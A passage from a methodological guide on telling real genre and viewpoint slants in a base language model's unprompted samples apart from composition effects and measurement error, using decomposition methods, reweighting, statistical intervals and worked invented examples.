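gap = Σ (πᵢ − aᵢ) vᵢ + Σ aᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ) + Σ (πᵢ − aᵢ)(uᵢ − vᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of the change in genre mix, the second is the effect of changes within genres, and the third is their interaction. If the label-shift assumption holds, the distribution of text within each genre is the same on both sides, so the second and third sums are zero.

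Here is an invented example, with shares far above real ones to keep the arithmetic visible:

| Genre | Share of corpus | With the view | Share of samples | With the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 20% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Forums | 50% | 10% | 35% | 12% |
| Reference | 30% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| All texts | 100% | 11.6% | 100% | 15.3% |

The representation ratio is 1.32, and the gap is 3.7 percentage points. The parts are:

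- **Genre mix:** 0.15 × 30 − 0.15 × 10 = 3.0 points
- **Within genres:** 0.50 × 2 = 1.0 point, all of it from forums
- **Interaction:** −0.15 × 2 = −0.3 points

If the corpus had the model's genre mix but its own rate of the view within each genre, the view's share would rise by 3.0 points. If it had its own genre mix but the model's rates within genres, the share would rise by 1.0 point. The interaction is negative because the one genre where the view is more common in the model's samples also makes up a smaller share of those samples than of the corpus.

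The method comes from demography. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace it to a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa, who wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from differences in age, sex and race. She gave both a two-part and a three-part version. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca independently published a regression method for splitting wage gaps in a similar way. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two methods give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variable is a set of categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Data on viewpoint by genre fit this description. They also note that Kitagawa's method needs only the shares and rates, so a reader can decompose a published table without access to the texts.

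With 10,000 texts on each side and correct labels, the standard errors are 0.23 points for the shift in genres, 0.45 for the change within genres and 0.22 for the interaction (own calculation). The shift in genres is clear, the change within genres only just differs from zero, and the interaction could easily be chance. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, warns that earlier formulas treated the group averages as known exactly, which mainly makes the part due to the mix look too precise. Making the same assumption here would lower the standard error for the shift in genres from 0.23 to 0.17 and leave the one for the change within genres unchanged (own calculation). The bootstrap avoids this problem if each round redraws whole texts with both of their labels.

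### Totals that hide or reverse the change

Even if the overall fraction of texts that express the view matches the corpus, the fractions within each genre may not. The next table uses the same corpus with two other invented sets of samples. Each cell gives a genre's share of all texts, then the fraction of that genre's texts that express the view.

| | Corpus | Effects cancel | Total moves against every genre |
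|---|---|---|---|
| News | 20%, 30% | 30%, 26% | 40%, 28% |
| Forums | 50%, 10% | 40%, 8% | 30%, 9% |
| Reference | 30%, 2% | 30%, 2% | 30%, 1% |
| All texts with the view | 11.6% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Genre mix | | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Within genres | | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Interaction | | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In the "effects cancel" column, the representation ratio is 1, yet the model expresses the view less often in both news and forums. In the last column, the view is rarer in all three genres, but its overall share rises from 11.6% to 14.2%, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. An analyst who saw only the overall share would wrongly conclude that the model favours the view.

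The split between supporters and opponents can shift in the same way. Suppose that, among texts that take a side on a policy, 60% of news texts and 40% of forum texts support it. If each genre supplies half of these texts in the corpus, overall support is 50%. If news supplies 70% of them in the samples, overall support is 54%, even though the split within each genre is the same (own calculation). This calculation weights each genre by its share of the texts that take a side, not its share of all texts.

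### Which side supplies the weights

The three-part formula values a change in genres at the corpus's rates and a change in views at the corpus's genre shares. One could equally use the rates and shares of the samples. Jann gives both versions and mentions Oaxaca's name for the choice, the "index number problem". Kitagawa's two-part version avoids choosing by averaging the two sides:

gap = Σ (πᵢ − aᵢ)(uᵢ + vᵢ)/2 + Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)(πᵢ + aᵢ)/2

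Another two-part version, which *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) sets out in general notation, takes the rates from one side and the shares from the other. For the original example, the versions give the following results in percentage points (own calculations):

| Weights | Genre mix | Within genres | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
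| Corpus | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Samples | 2.7 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Average of the two | 2.85 | 0.85 | none |
| Corpus rates, sample shares | 3.0 | 0.7 | none |

Here the choice hardly matters, since the genre mix explains between 73% and 81% of the gap in every version. It matters a great deal when a genre's share of texts and the fraction of its texts expressing the view both change sharply. Suppose only news expresses the view, news grows from 10% to 40% of texts, and the fraction of news with the view also grows from 10% to 40%. The total rises from 1% to 16%. The genre mix accounts for 3 of the 15 points with corpus weights and 12 with sample weights (own calculation). No formula can determine which figure is right, because most of the rise required both changes at once.

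Corpus weights suit this method best because the question is how the model differs from its corpus. The interaction should stay a separate number so that readers can see when it is large.

Each genre's contribution to the mix effect depends on the baseline, because genre shares sum to 100% and more news has to mean less of something else. In the original example, with rates measured from zero, the extra news adds 4.5 points and the missing forum threads take away 1.5. If we instead measure rates relative to the corpus average of 11.6%, the extra news adds 2.76 points and the missing forum threads add 0.24, because the view is slightly less common in forum threads than average (own calculation). The total is 3.0 points either way. Jann describes a related problem with categories in regressions, where the figure for each category depends on which one the analyst leaves out as the base.

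### How fine the genres should be

A change within a broad genre can be a change in the mix of narrower ones. In the example, the fraction of forum threads with the view rises from 10% in the corpus to 12% in the samples. This would happen if 42% of political threads and 2% of other threads expressed the view in both, and political threads made up 20% of forum threads in the corpus and 25% in the samples. With political and other threads as separate genres, the genre mix would account for all 3.7 points, and none would come from changes within genres (own calculation).

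Both results are correct. The coarse one shows that the model's forum threads lean further towards the view, while the fine one shows that the model starts political threads more often and then treats them as people do. If the splitting goes far enough, it becomes circular, because a genre called "threads that express the view" would turn any slant into a difference in mix. A reader should therefore be able to assign a text to a category without knowing the position it takes.

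Fine categories also contain too few texts each. Wettig and colleagues combine their 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 pairs, so a batch of 10,000 texts would average about 17 per pair. If 6% of texts express the view, an average pair would contain about one that does. Individual websites would be far worse as categories. In a crawl of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues found 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages and 14.7 million with fewer.

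Topic and format are nearly independent, so multiplying a topic's share by a format's share gives a fair estimate of how common most topic-format pairs are, with exceptions such as documentation about software. The analyst still has to count the viewpoints within each pair.

If a genre has no samples, it has no uᵢ, so the within-genre part can't be calculated. If it has very few, the result is unreliable. When a genre is 5% of the corpus but only 10 of the 10,000 samples belong to it, changing one label in those 10 moves the within-genre part by half a percentage point (own calculation), which is half the total effect in the example. It is better to merge such a genre with one whose texts express the view about as often in the corpus, and to choose which genres to merge before looking at the views in the samples.

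A reasonable approach is to run the decomposition with a few broad genres, then with all 24 formats, then with the formats split into political and other texts. If the within-genre part shrinks at each step, the apparent slant was probably a difference in what the model writes about. If it stays the same, the slant is more likely to be real, although differences that none of the categories capture could still explain it.

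### Labelling errors that differ by genre

Using the same stance classifier on the samples and the corpus is not enough here, because errors that are identical for both no longer cancel when the genre mix differs.

Suppose the view appears in 5% of both news and forum texts, and the classifier's only error is assigning it to 10% of the news articles that lack it. The measured rate in news is then 14.5%. If the model writes 15 percentage points more news and 15 points less forum text than the corpus, the view will seem to rise by 1.4 points, although its true share hasn't changed (own calculation). The decomposition would give a plausible but wrong explanation by attributing this rise to the genre mix.

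A classifier that misses some texts with the view can distort the split while barely changing the total. In the original example, it might find 90% of these texts in news and reference but only half in forums, where people use more irony and slang. The measured gap would then be 3.65 points, close to the true 3.7, but the part within forums would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 and the part from the genre mix would rise from 3.0 to 3.3 (own calculation).

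The remedy is to apply the confusion-matrix correction to each genre's rate separately before decomposing. In the forum case, measured rates of 5% and 6% with a recall of 50% become 10% and 12% again. The correction requires hand-labelled texts from every genre that matters, and an overall accuracy figure can't replace them. The stance classifier in *IssueBench*, for example, almost never confuses support with opposition and reaches an average F1 of 0.88 when positions are grouped into broad classes, but these results don't show whether its errors are more common in some kinds of text than in others.

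Mistakes in the genre labels can make a shift in genres look like a shift in viewpoints within a genre. Suppose the genre labeller puts 20% of news articles into forums, in both the corpus and the samples. News expresses the view more often than forums do, and the samples contain more news, so the mislabelled articles raise the measured rate in forums more in the samples than in the corpus. The measured rate is 11.5% in the corpus and 15.0% in the samples, while the true rates are 10% and 12%. These errors almost double the within-genre part of the shift, from 1.0 to 1.9 points, and reduce the mix part from 3.0 to 2.2 (own calculation). An analyst who finds a slant in one genre should therefore read some of the texts responsible for it and check that they belong to that genre.

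### Holding the genre mix fixed

If only the views within genres matter, the analyst can reweight the samples to match the corpus's genre mix, then compare the overall share of each viewpoint. Demographers call this standardisation. *The role of residential mobility in reproducing socioeconomic stratification* distinguishes standardisation, which holds composition constant to compare rates, from decomposition, which calculates how much of the difference comes from composition and how much from rates.

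Every sample gets the weight aᵢ/πᵢ, its genre's share of the corpus divided by its share of the samples. In the original example, a news article counts as 0.57 of a text, a forum thread as 1.43 and a reference page as 1. The reweighted share of the view is

0.20 × 30% + 0.50 × 12% + 0.30 × 2% = 12.6%

This is 1.0 point above the corpus, the same as the within-genre part with corpus weights. Reweighting has the advantage that the analyst can calculate each text's weight once and reuse it for every issue, or for something other than viewpoints, such as how often texts mention a politician.

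Unequal weights reduce precision somewhat. The 10,000 samples here give about as much precision as 8,900 equally weighted ones (own calculation). The loss is much larger when a genre is far rarer in the samples than in the corpus. If a genre makes up 5% of the corpus but 0.1% of the samples, each of its sampled texts counts 50 times, and a few unusual ones can determine the result. Reweighting also hides the genre shift, so a report should give the unweighted share as well.

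Another way to hold the mix of genres constant is to make the model write in one genre at a time. *IssueBench* does something similar for assistants by putting each of 212 issues into the same 1,000 templates for writing requests. The mix of requests is then identical for every issue, so it can't explain why a model supports one policy and opposes another. Each of eight models took a single position in at least half of its responses on 156 to 180 of the issues, counting neutrality as a position. But these results aren't compared with a training corpus, and a base model can't be relied on to follow a request.

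The analyst can have a base model continue real documents, as for rare issues, but use only forum threads. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% with 80% probability takes about 3,800 texts on each side. Getting that many forum threads without a prompt would take about 11,000 samples if forums are 35% of the output, and 190,000 if they are 2% (own calculations).

Real openings also fix the subject of each text, so if the model's forum threads lean towards the view only because the model generates more political threads, this test won't detect it. To let the subject vary, the analyst can apply the 100-token screen to unprompted samples and corpus documents again, this time keeping only the forum threads. That saves much less computing time but measures the same thing as the within-genre part of the decomposition.

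### A parallel from image generation

Research on image generators offers a real case in which most of an apparent slant came from comparing different kinds of text. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, which produces images from written prompts and trained on public pairs of images and captions. They asked whether it exaggerates the link between gender and occupation. For 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used another model to classify the people shown as female or male. They then did the same for training images whose captions mention the occupation. Their measure is

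amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. It is positive when the generated images are further from an even split. They left out occupations whose imbalance changed direction.

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images. Across all occupations and prompts, this amplification of the gender imbalance averaged 12.57 percentage points. However, 59.5% of the training captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, and they stated it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Leaving out images whose captions state gender therefore lowers the percentage of women in the training images of male-dominated jobs.

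For engineers, the training images were 40% female where the caption gave a gender and 10% female where it didn't. The overall figure was 25%, so the two kinds of caption were about equally common. None of the prompts gave a gender, so the whole drop of 15 points, from 25% to 10%, comes from the change in the mix of captions rather than from a change within either kind (own calculation).

Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. Captions with the word "president" often meant the president of a company or club, but the model treated the prompt as referring to a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

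| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as prompts, gender not stated | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure is low partly because the model followed a caption's stated gender 98.41% of the time, which left little room for amplification. The 2.05 figure is the better estimate of what the model adds by itself. Amplification also varied with the wording of the prompt, which the averages don't show. After both adjustments to the captions, it was 1.11 points for one prompt and 8.72 for another.

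A similar problem arises with text samples that start from neutral prompts. A phrase such as "This article presents" selects certain genres, just as a prompt that doesn't mention gender selects one kind of caption. If we compared the samples with the whole corpus, we would mistake that selection for the model's slant. A fair comparison uses corpus documents that contain the same phrase in the same position.

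The case for removing the genre part is weaker for samples that start from the document marker. Seshadri and colleagues chose the prompts, so they caused the mismatch in their study. When a base model has no prompt, the genres come from the model itself. If it writes too much news, and the view is more common in news, readers of its output meet the view more often. The genre part is then worth reporting separately rather than removing as an error.

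Image generators also have settings that can cause amplification without any change to the model. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) varied only the sampling procedure. In Stable Diffusion's portraits of lawyers, the share with the stereotypical gender ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending on the number of steps used to produce each image. In smaller models with known training data, steering images more strongly towards their labels could turn a reduction in bias into an amplification. The closest equivalents for text are temperature and truncation, so some of the amplification in image studies may have no counterpart in text sampled at temperature 1.

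Images generated without a prompt are a better match for unprompted text. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained image models on celebrity faces and on clothing and generated 10,000 images at a time. They then ran the same classifier on the generated images and on held-out real images. For attributes with a clear boundary, such as eyeglasses, the lowest average shift was 0.71 points for faces and 0.98 for clothing. For graded attributes, such as smiling, the lowest averages were 3.25 for faces and 4.73 for clothing.

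Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's cut-off. Many faces score close to the cut-off between smiling and not smiling, so a slight change in the images moves many of them across it. They sorted the attributes by how many images lie near the cut-off, so some of the contrast follows from the sorting, but the mechanism probably affects viewpoints too. Suppose 8% of opinion columns have stance scores spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, the cut-off is 0.5, and the model hedges slightly more than people do, which lowers every score by 0.05. Then 4% of the columns lose their label. In a genre with only 1% of its texts in that range, 0.5% of the texts lose theirs (own calculation). Before reporting a shift within one genre, the analyst should repeat the count with cut-offs of, say, 0.3 and 0.7, and also compare the average scores.

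## Telling real over- or under-representation from measurement error

Suppose an analyst draws 10,000 samples from a finished base model, starting each one from the document marker, and a classifier labels 480 of them as product reviews. Published labels for the model's main pretraining mixture put reviews at 3.0% of documents. The representation ratio is 1.6, so the model seems to write far too many reviews. (The data in this example are invented, and the ratios and intervals are own calculations.)

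Five tests can show whether such a gap is real and where it comes from. They are ordered from least to most work, so that researchers can rule out formatting errors before training a new model.

### Held-out documents in place of samples

In the null comparison, the analyst runs corpus documents through the pipeline as if the model had written them. The analyst draws documents that were not used to build the labeller, converts them to tokens and back, cuts them to the samples' length, trims loops, labels them and applies the confusion-matrix correction. Because the model wrote none of these texts, any ratio other than 1 comes from chance or the pipeline.

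In the example, ten batches of 10,000 held-out documents average 360 reviews each, compared with the 300 implied by the published labels. Those labels came from whole pages, and many review pages end with a long list of related products, which the 500-token cut removes. The pipeline alone therefore produces a ratio of 1.2. The model's 480 reviews should be compared with 360, which lowers its ratio from 1.6 to 1.33. If the held-out documents had averaged 480 reviews, the pipeline would explain the whole gap.

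The variation between batches can also show whether the documents were sampled independently. If they were, and batches of 10,000 documents average 360 reviews, the standard deviation of the count should be about 19. If it is 40 instead, the documents aren't independent, perhaps because the analyst drew runs of pages from the same websites. The usual formulas would then give intervals that are too narrow.

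As a null comparison in their study of image models, Zhang and colleagues compared attribute frequencies in random sets of 10,000 real images with those in the full held-out set. The differences were much smaller than for generated images, so chance alone couldn't explain the models' shifts. Their measure especially needs this check because it averages absolute differences, which are positive even when they come only from chance. For an attribute found in 20% of images, chance alone produces an average difference of about 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 images (own calculation).

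The null comparison can't detect mistakes that the labeller makes only on generated text, because the held-out documents are human writing.

### An interval that allows for many categories

The next test is whether the remaining gap could be chance. It uses the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 0.5 are then equally far from no difference. If x of n samples and y of m corpus documents belong to the category, the 95% interval for the logarithm of the ratio R is

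ln R ± 1.96 × √(1/x − 1/n + 1/y − 1/m)

For reviews, x is 480, n is 10,000, y is 3,600 and m is 100,000, which gives an interval for R from 1.21 to 1.46. Errors in the confusion matrix widen this interval, and the bootstrap accounts for them.

Even if the model matched its corpus perfectly, an analyst who examined 24 formats would have about a 71% chance of finding at least one false gap, meaning a 95% interval that excludes 1 (own calculation, treating the categories as independent). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by 24, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 3.08. The interval for reviews then widens to between 1.15 and 1.54, which still excludes 1.

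Rare genres need a larger measured ratio to pass the corrected test. With the same numbers of samples and documents, a genre with a 1% share of the corpus would need a ratio of about 1.33, and one with a 0.1% share would need about 2.1 (own calculation). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and is suitable if the aim is only to list gaps worth investigating. It sorts the 24 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × rank / 24, and keeps that category and all those before it. On average, at most about 5% of the listed gaps should be false.

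An interval that includes 1 doesn't prove that the model produces the genre at the right rate. If the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.7, the model could still be producing the genre at up to 1.7 times that rate.

### A second labeller and a second way to start

A second labeller is a useful check only if it works differently from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same labels will probably make the same mistakes, so a trained classifier and a prompted language model are a better pair. In the example, the second labeller finds reviews in 4.2% of samples and 3.2% of held-out documents. Its narrower definition of a review lowers both shares, but their ratio is 1.31, almost the same as the first labeller's 1.33. If the ratio had fallen to 1, the next step would be to read the samples on which the labellers disagree, which might be advertisements written to sound like a satisfied customer.

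Broken text can also produce a gap that depends on how the labeller classifies it. Kwon and Zou found that the repetitive outputs of Llama models included many links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. One labeller might count these outputs as social media pages and another as garbled text.

The analyst should then change how the samples start, because starting from the start marker alone can badly skew them. *Moir* (2026) reports that more than 52% of outputs from an assistant version of OLMo 2 began with the chat marker that introduces the assistant's turn. Adding one random token at the start reduced the share of the most common first token to 0.66%. A base model whose last training stage included chat transcripts could have a similar problem.

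Token shares remain the better comparison for samples that start from a random token. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) supports this. It compared Pythia's predictions with exact counts of what followed the same tokens in the model's training data. The predictions matched the counts about equally well whether the counts came from the start or the middle of training windows. This suggests that Pythia predicts what follows a lone first token as if that token could have come from anywhere in a document.

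For the review example, the analyst uses first tokens from corpus documents, so the samples can still be compared with document shares. The count falls from 480 to 410, and the ratio from 1.33 to 1.14, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.26. More than half of the excess seems to depend on the first token.

Sampling settings also need checking. According to *GRAFT* (2026), one GPT-2 model used the rarest words at 0.00 to 1.27 times the human rate, depending only on how the program picked each token. An analyst who saw only one of those settings could have attributed the difference from the human rate to training.

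### Continuing real documents

A model can produce too many reviews because it starts too many, or because texts that start as something else turn into reviews. If oⱼ is the share of samples that open as genre j, and Tⱼᵢ is the fraction of those that end up labelled as genre i, the final share of genre i is

πᵢ = Σⱼ oⱼ Tⱼᵢ

The continuation test replaces the model's own openings with real ones in corpus proportions. The analyst takes 10,000 random held-out documents, gives the model the first 50 tokens of each, and lets it continue. The labeller then reads only the part after the opening, in both the generated text and the original document, because the 50 real tokens would help it identify the right genre and hide any drift. The analyst has to leave documents of fewer than 50 tokens out of both sides of the comparison, so can't use the test to explain a gap in a genre of very short texts.

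In the example, 350 of the real continuations and 355 of the generated ones are reviews. The ratio is 1.01, so the gap has disappeared. The model continues reviews properly but starts too many of them. If 460 of the generated continuations had been reviews, the ratio would have stayed at 1.31, and the analyst would look for genres in which the generated text turns into a review partway through.

Each generated text has a real counterpart, so this test is more precise than a comparison of two unrelated sets. Suppose 35 documents are reviews only in the original version and 40 only in the generated version. In every other pair, both versions have the same label, so the uncertainty comes from these 75 documents. The 95% interval for the ratio of generated to original reviews is 0.97 to 1.06, compared with 0.88 to 1.17 for unrelated sets of the same size.

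The conclusion depends on the model continuing its own openings much as it continues real ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested a version of this assumption with a model trained on Wikipedia. The model continued passages of 20 to 60 tokens, taken either from real articles or from its own output. On automatic measures, the next 20 tokens scored at most about 1% better after real text. Human raters scored continuations of real text about 1% higher for quality and 3% higher for consistency, and the difference didn't grow with the length of the passage. Shuffling the words of the real passages lowered scores on one automatic measure by 6 to 10%.

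These results are reassuring for short openings, but all the text was encyclopedic, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model changes genre. The continuation test is worth repeating with openings of 10 and 100 tokens. If a gap disappears only with the longer openings, the first few words don't yet determine the genre.

### Earlier checkpoints and small models

The last test is to find when in training the gap appears. In the example, the developers released a checkpoint from the end of the main training stage. This checkpoint produces 370 reviews in 10,000 samples, a ratio of 1.03 with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.14. The excess therefore arose in the last stage, whose mixture contains 12% reviews. If the output reflects a blend of the two mixtures, the last stage's mixture has a weight of about 14%. The model writes a higher proportion of reviews than its main mixture contains, but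 it seems to have learned this from its data.

A ratio that moves steadily towards 1 during training suggests that the model hadn't finished learning the mix. One that stays at 1.33 throughout suggests either a lasting bias in the model or an error in the pipeline that shows up only in generated text. Several checkpoints are better than one because frequencies can fluctuate. In the image models of Zhang and colleagues, the share of faces that looked young was still rising and falling late in training.

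If there are no checkpoints, the analyst can train a small model on a known mixture and put its samples through the same pipeline. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained 460-million-parameter models on chosen mixtures of 10 billion tokens, and each took about six hours on eight GPUs. They wanted to predict test scores, but such models would work here too. It is best to train at least two, for example one with reviews as 3.6% of its training documents and one with 7.2%. If the measured share of reviews doesn't roughly double, either the small model isn't reproducing the change or the pipeline isn't detecting it.

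Small models are also noisier. Izzo compared versions of Pythia that differed only in their random starting values and data order. For the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the next-token predictions of two training runs differed more from each other, on average, than from the corpus. The larger models showed the reverse. A gap found in a single small model may therefore be an accident of that run, so the analyst should train at least three versions.

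### Patterns and likely causes

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Held-out documents show the same gap | Text length, formatting or labels differ between the two sides |
| The interval includes 1 after allowing for all categories | Chance, or too few samples to tell |
| Only one labeller finds the gap | That labeller misreads generated text, or the definitions differ |
| The gap depends on how the samples start | The starting method favours some genres |
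| The gap disappears with real openings | The model starts the genre too often or too rarely |
| The gap remains with real openings | Texts change genre as they continue |
| The gap first appears in the last training stage | The last data mixture |
| The gap shrinks steadily during training | The model has not finished learning the mix |
| A small model with a known mixture shows the same gap | An error specific to generated text, or a bias that both models share |
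| All genres are slightly too rare, and garbled text is too common | Broken text displaces every genre |

One gap can have several causes. In the review example, differences in text length explained a third of the excess of 180 reviews, and the last data mixture explained most of the rest.

### Rare text and broken text

Models depart from their data in ways that measurement error can't explain. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) gave a clear early demonstration in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they made a language in which they could calculate each sentence's true probability. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to be learned. They then trained new models on a million sentences from that language and compared the new models'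 probabilities with the true ones on another 500,000 sentences.

The new models gave these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Some shortfall was inevitable, because on text from the true language, the model's log probability minus the true log probability averages −KL(p‖q), which is negative for any imperfect model. Where the missing probability went is more informative. When LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each sentence, such as swapping or deleting tokens, the models gave the resulting nonsense far too much probability. Common sentences didn't gain any of the missing probability. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off, and a larger model did only slightly better than a small one.

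Most sentences in a common genre are individually rare, so a sentence's rarity doesn't show that its genre is rare. If broken text took 5% of the output and displaced the same fraction of every genre, each genre would have a ratio of 0.95 and the mix among readable texts would still be right. The experiment used separate sentences of at most 128 tokens, so it can't show whether some genres lose more than others.

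Izzo's results extend these findings to real text and models of up to 12 billion parameters. They compare the model's predicted probabilities with the corpus frequencies using total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On a sample chosen to cover both rare and common contexts, the distance was at most 0.0056 for 20% of contexts. Agreement was best for templates and standard pieces of code, where only one continuation is likely. The largest distances mostly came from contexts that occur only once or twice in the corpus, which is too few to estimate the probabilities reliably.

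But some contexts with more than 10,000 occurrences also fitted badly, and these tended to be ones that many different tokens can follow. Among frequent contexts, the rank correlation between this openness and the distance was 0.81 for the largest model. For example, the distance was 0.79 for a fragment of Java code that occurs 14,151 times, just before the programmer names a variable. At that point the corpus was about as unpredictable as a choice among 310 equally likely tokens, and the model as a choice among 1,000 (own calculation). LeBrun and colleagues also found that models spread probability too widely. The two largest Pythia models began training from incorrect initial values, so they may fit worse than they should.

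This matters for genre counts because a document opening is also a very common context that almost anything can follow. Fit was better in longer contexts, but the opening marker has no text before it. Izzo didn't test document openings, and errors among tokens that begin the same genre wouldn't change the mix. Still, the result makes errors in the choice of genre more plausible than one would expect from the low average loss.

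*GRAFT* reports a shortage of rare words in text from ELF, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into text in repeated steps instead of adding one token at a time. In 1,000 unprompted texts, ELF used common words at almost exactly the human rate but the rarest ones far too seldom, and the shortage was the same at 105 million and 652 million parameters. No combination of settings raised its use of rare words above 0.65 times the human rate. A common quality score, the probability GPT-2 gives to the text, can hide this shortage because GPT-2 gives rare words a low probability.

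### Change as the text gets longer

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that GPT-2's output becomes more random as it gets longer. Cao and colleagues suggest that the same drift in larger base models starts when a model happens to produce a token that was rare in its training data. Prose has so many rare words that more training hardly reduces this risk, while code has fewer. Their measurements fit this explanation, since a model ten times larger drifts about 11% less on prose but about 50% less on code (own calculation from their average trends).

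Model size could therefore change a genre count even if the samples' openings stay the same. A larger model's code would remain recognisable for longer, while its stories would still become incoherent at nearly the same rate, so code would seem more common. Labelling only the first 200 tokens would reduce this effect. He et al. saw no such build-up of errors, but their texts were only about a tenth as long as Cao et al.'s.

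Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured resemblance to the corpus directly in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They used SmolLM and SmolLM2, small open models with public training data. They cut each generated text into passages of 50 to 500 tokens and searched the whole corpus for the passage closest in meaning to each one. They then divided the similarity by the typical score for passages of the same length from human text outside the corpus. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the corpus as new human writing is.

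Text from an empty prompt was closer to the corpus than text that continued a 1,000-token human passage. For base models, the score of the empty-prompt text fell as the passages being compared got longer. Removing incoherent texts from a hand-labelled subset made little difference, so incoherence doesn't seem to explain the result. Davydov and colleagues take the falling score as a sign that models don't simply reproduce their training data. But they varied the length of the passages, not their position in the text, so a model that joins familiar short passages in new ways would give the same result without drifting.

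The measure is also a poor guide to proportions, because a model that wrote only encyclopedia articles could score as very close to its corpus. The human texts were Reddit posts and scientific papers, so some of the difference between them and the model's unprompted text may come from comparing different genres.

### Shifts in how common things are

The image models of Zhang and colleagues are more relevant to estimating proportions, since they took no prompt and the researchers knew their training data. Even their lowest average shift, 0.71 percentage points, would matter for a rare genre. If a genre made up 1% of a corpus, that shift would give a ratio of 1.71 or 0.29 (own calculation).

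Training with three random seeds gave roughly the same attribute frequencies, which suggests the shift is systematic. Good image quality didn't guarantee the right proportions. BigGAN, an older type of model, matched the best model on one overall quality measure but had considerably larger shifts. A smaller version of the best model also had larger shifts, so tests on a small model may overstate the shifts in a large one.

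For text, the evidence is more favourable to faithful reproduction. Kang and colleagues found that base models give human dialogue about the same probability per token as their own output, while assistants give their own output a much higher probability than human dialogue. The match in base models is a good sign, but a wrong mix of genres would barely change it.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues drew 5,000 to 10,000 samples per model at temperature 1, starting from the document marker if the model had one, and used a language model to sort them into broad categories. For models trained on The Pile, RefinedWeb or the SmolLM corpus, they correlated each category's share of the samples with its share of the training data. The correlation was 0.92 for web pages, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic text, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books.

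The low correlation for books fits the poor estimates for that category in other studies. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The significance levels imply about 28 models (own calculation), but these share only three corpora, so a category's estimates need only put three corpora in the right order to correlate well. As with viewpoints, the correlation can't reveal an excess that all the models share. Liu and colleagues also excluded incoherent samples when calculating the shares, so their results can't show how much of the output was broken text.
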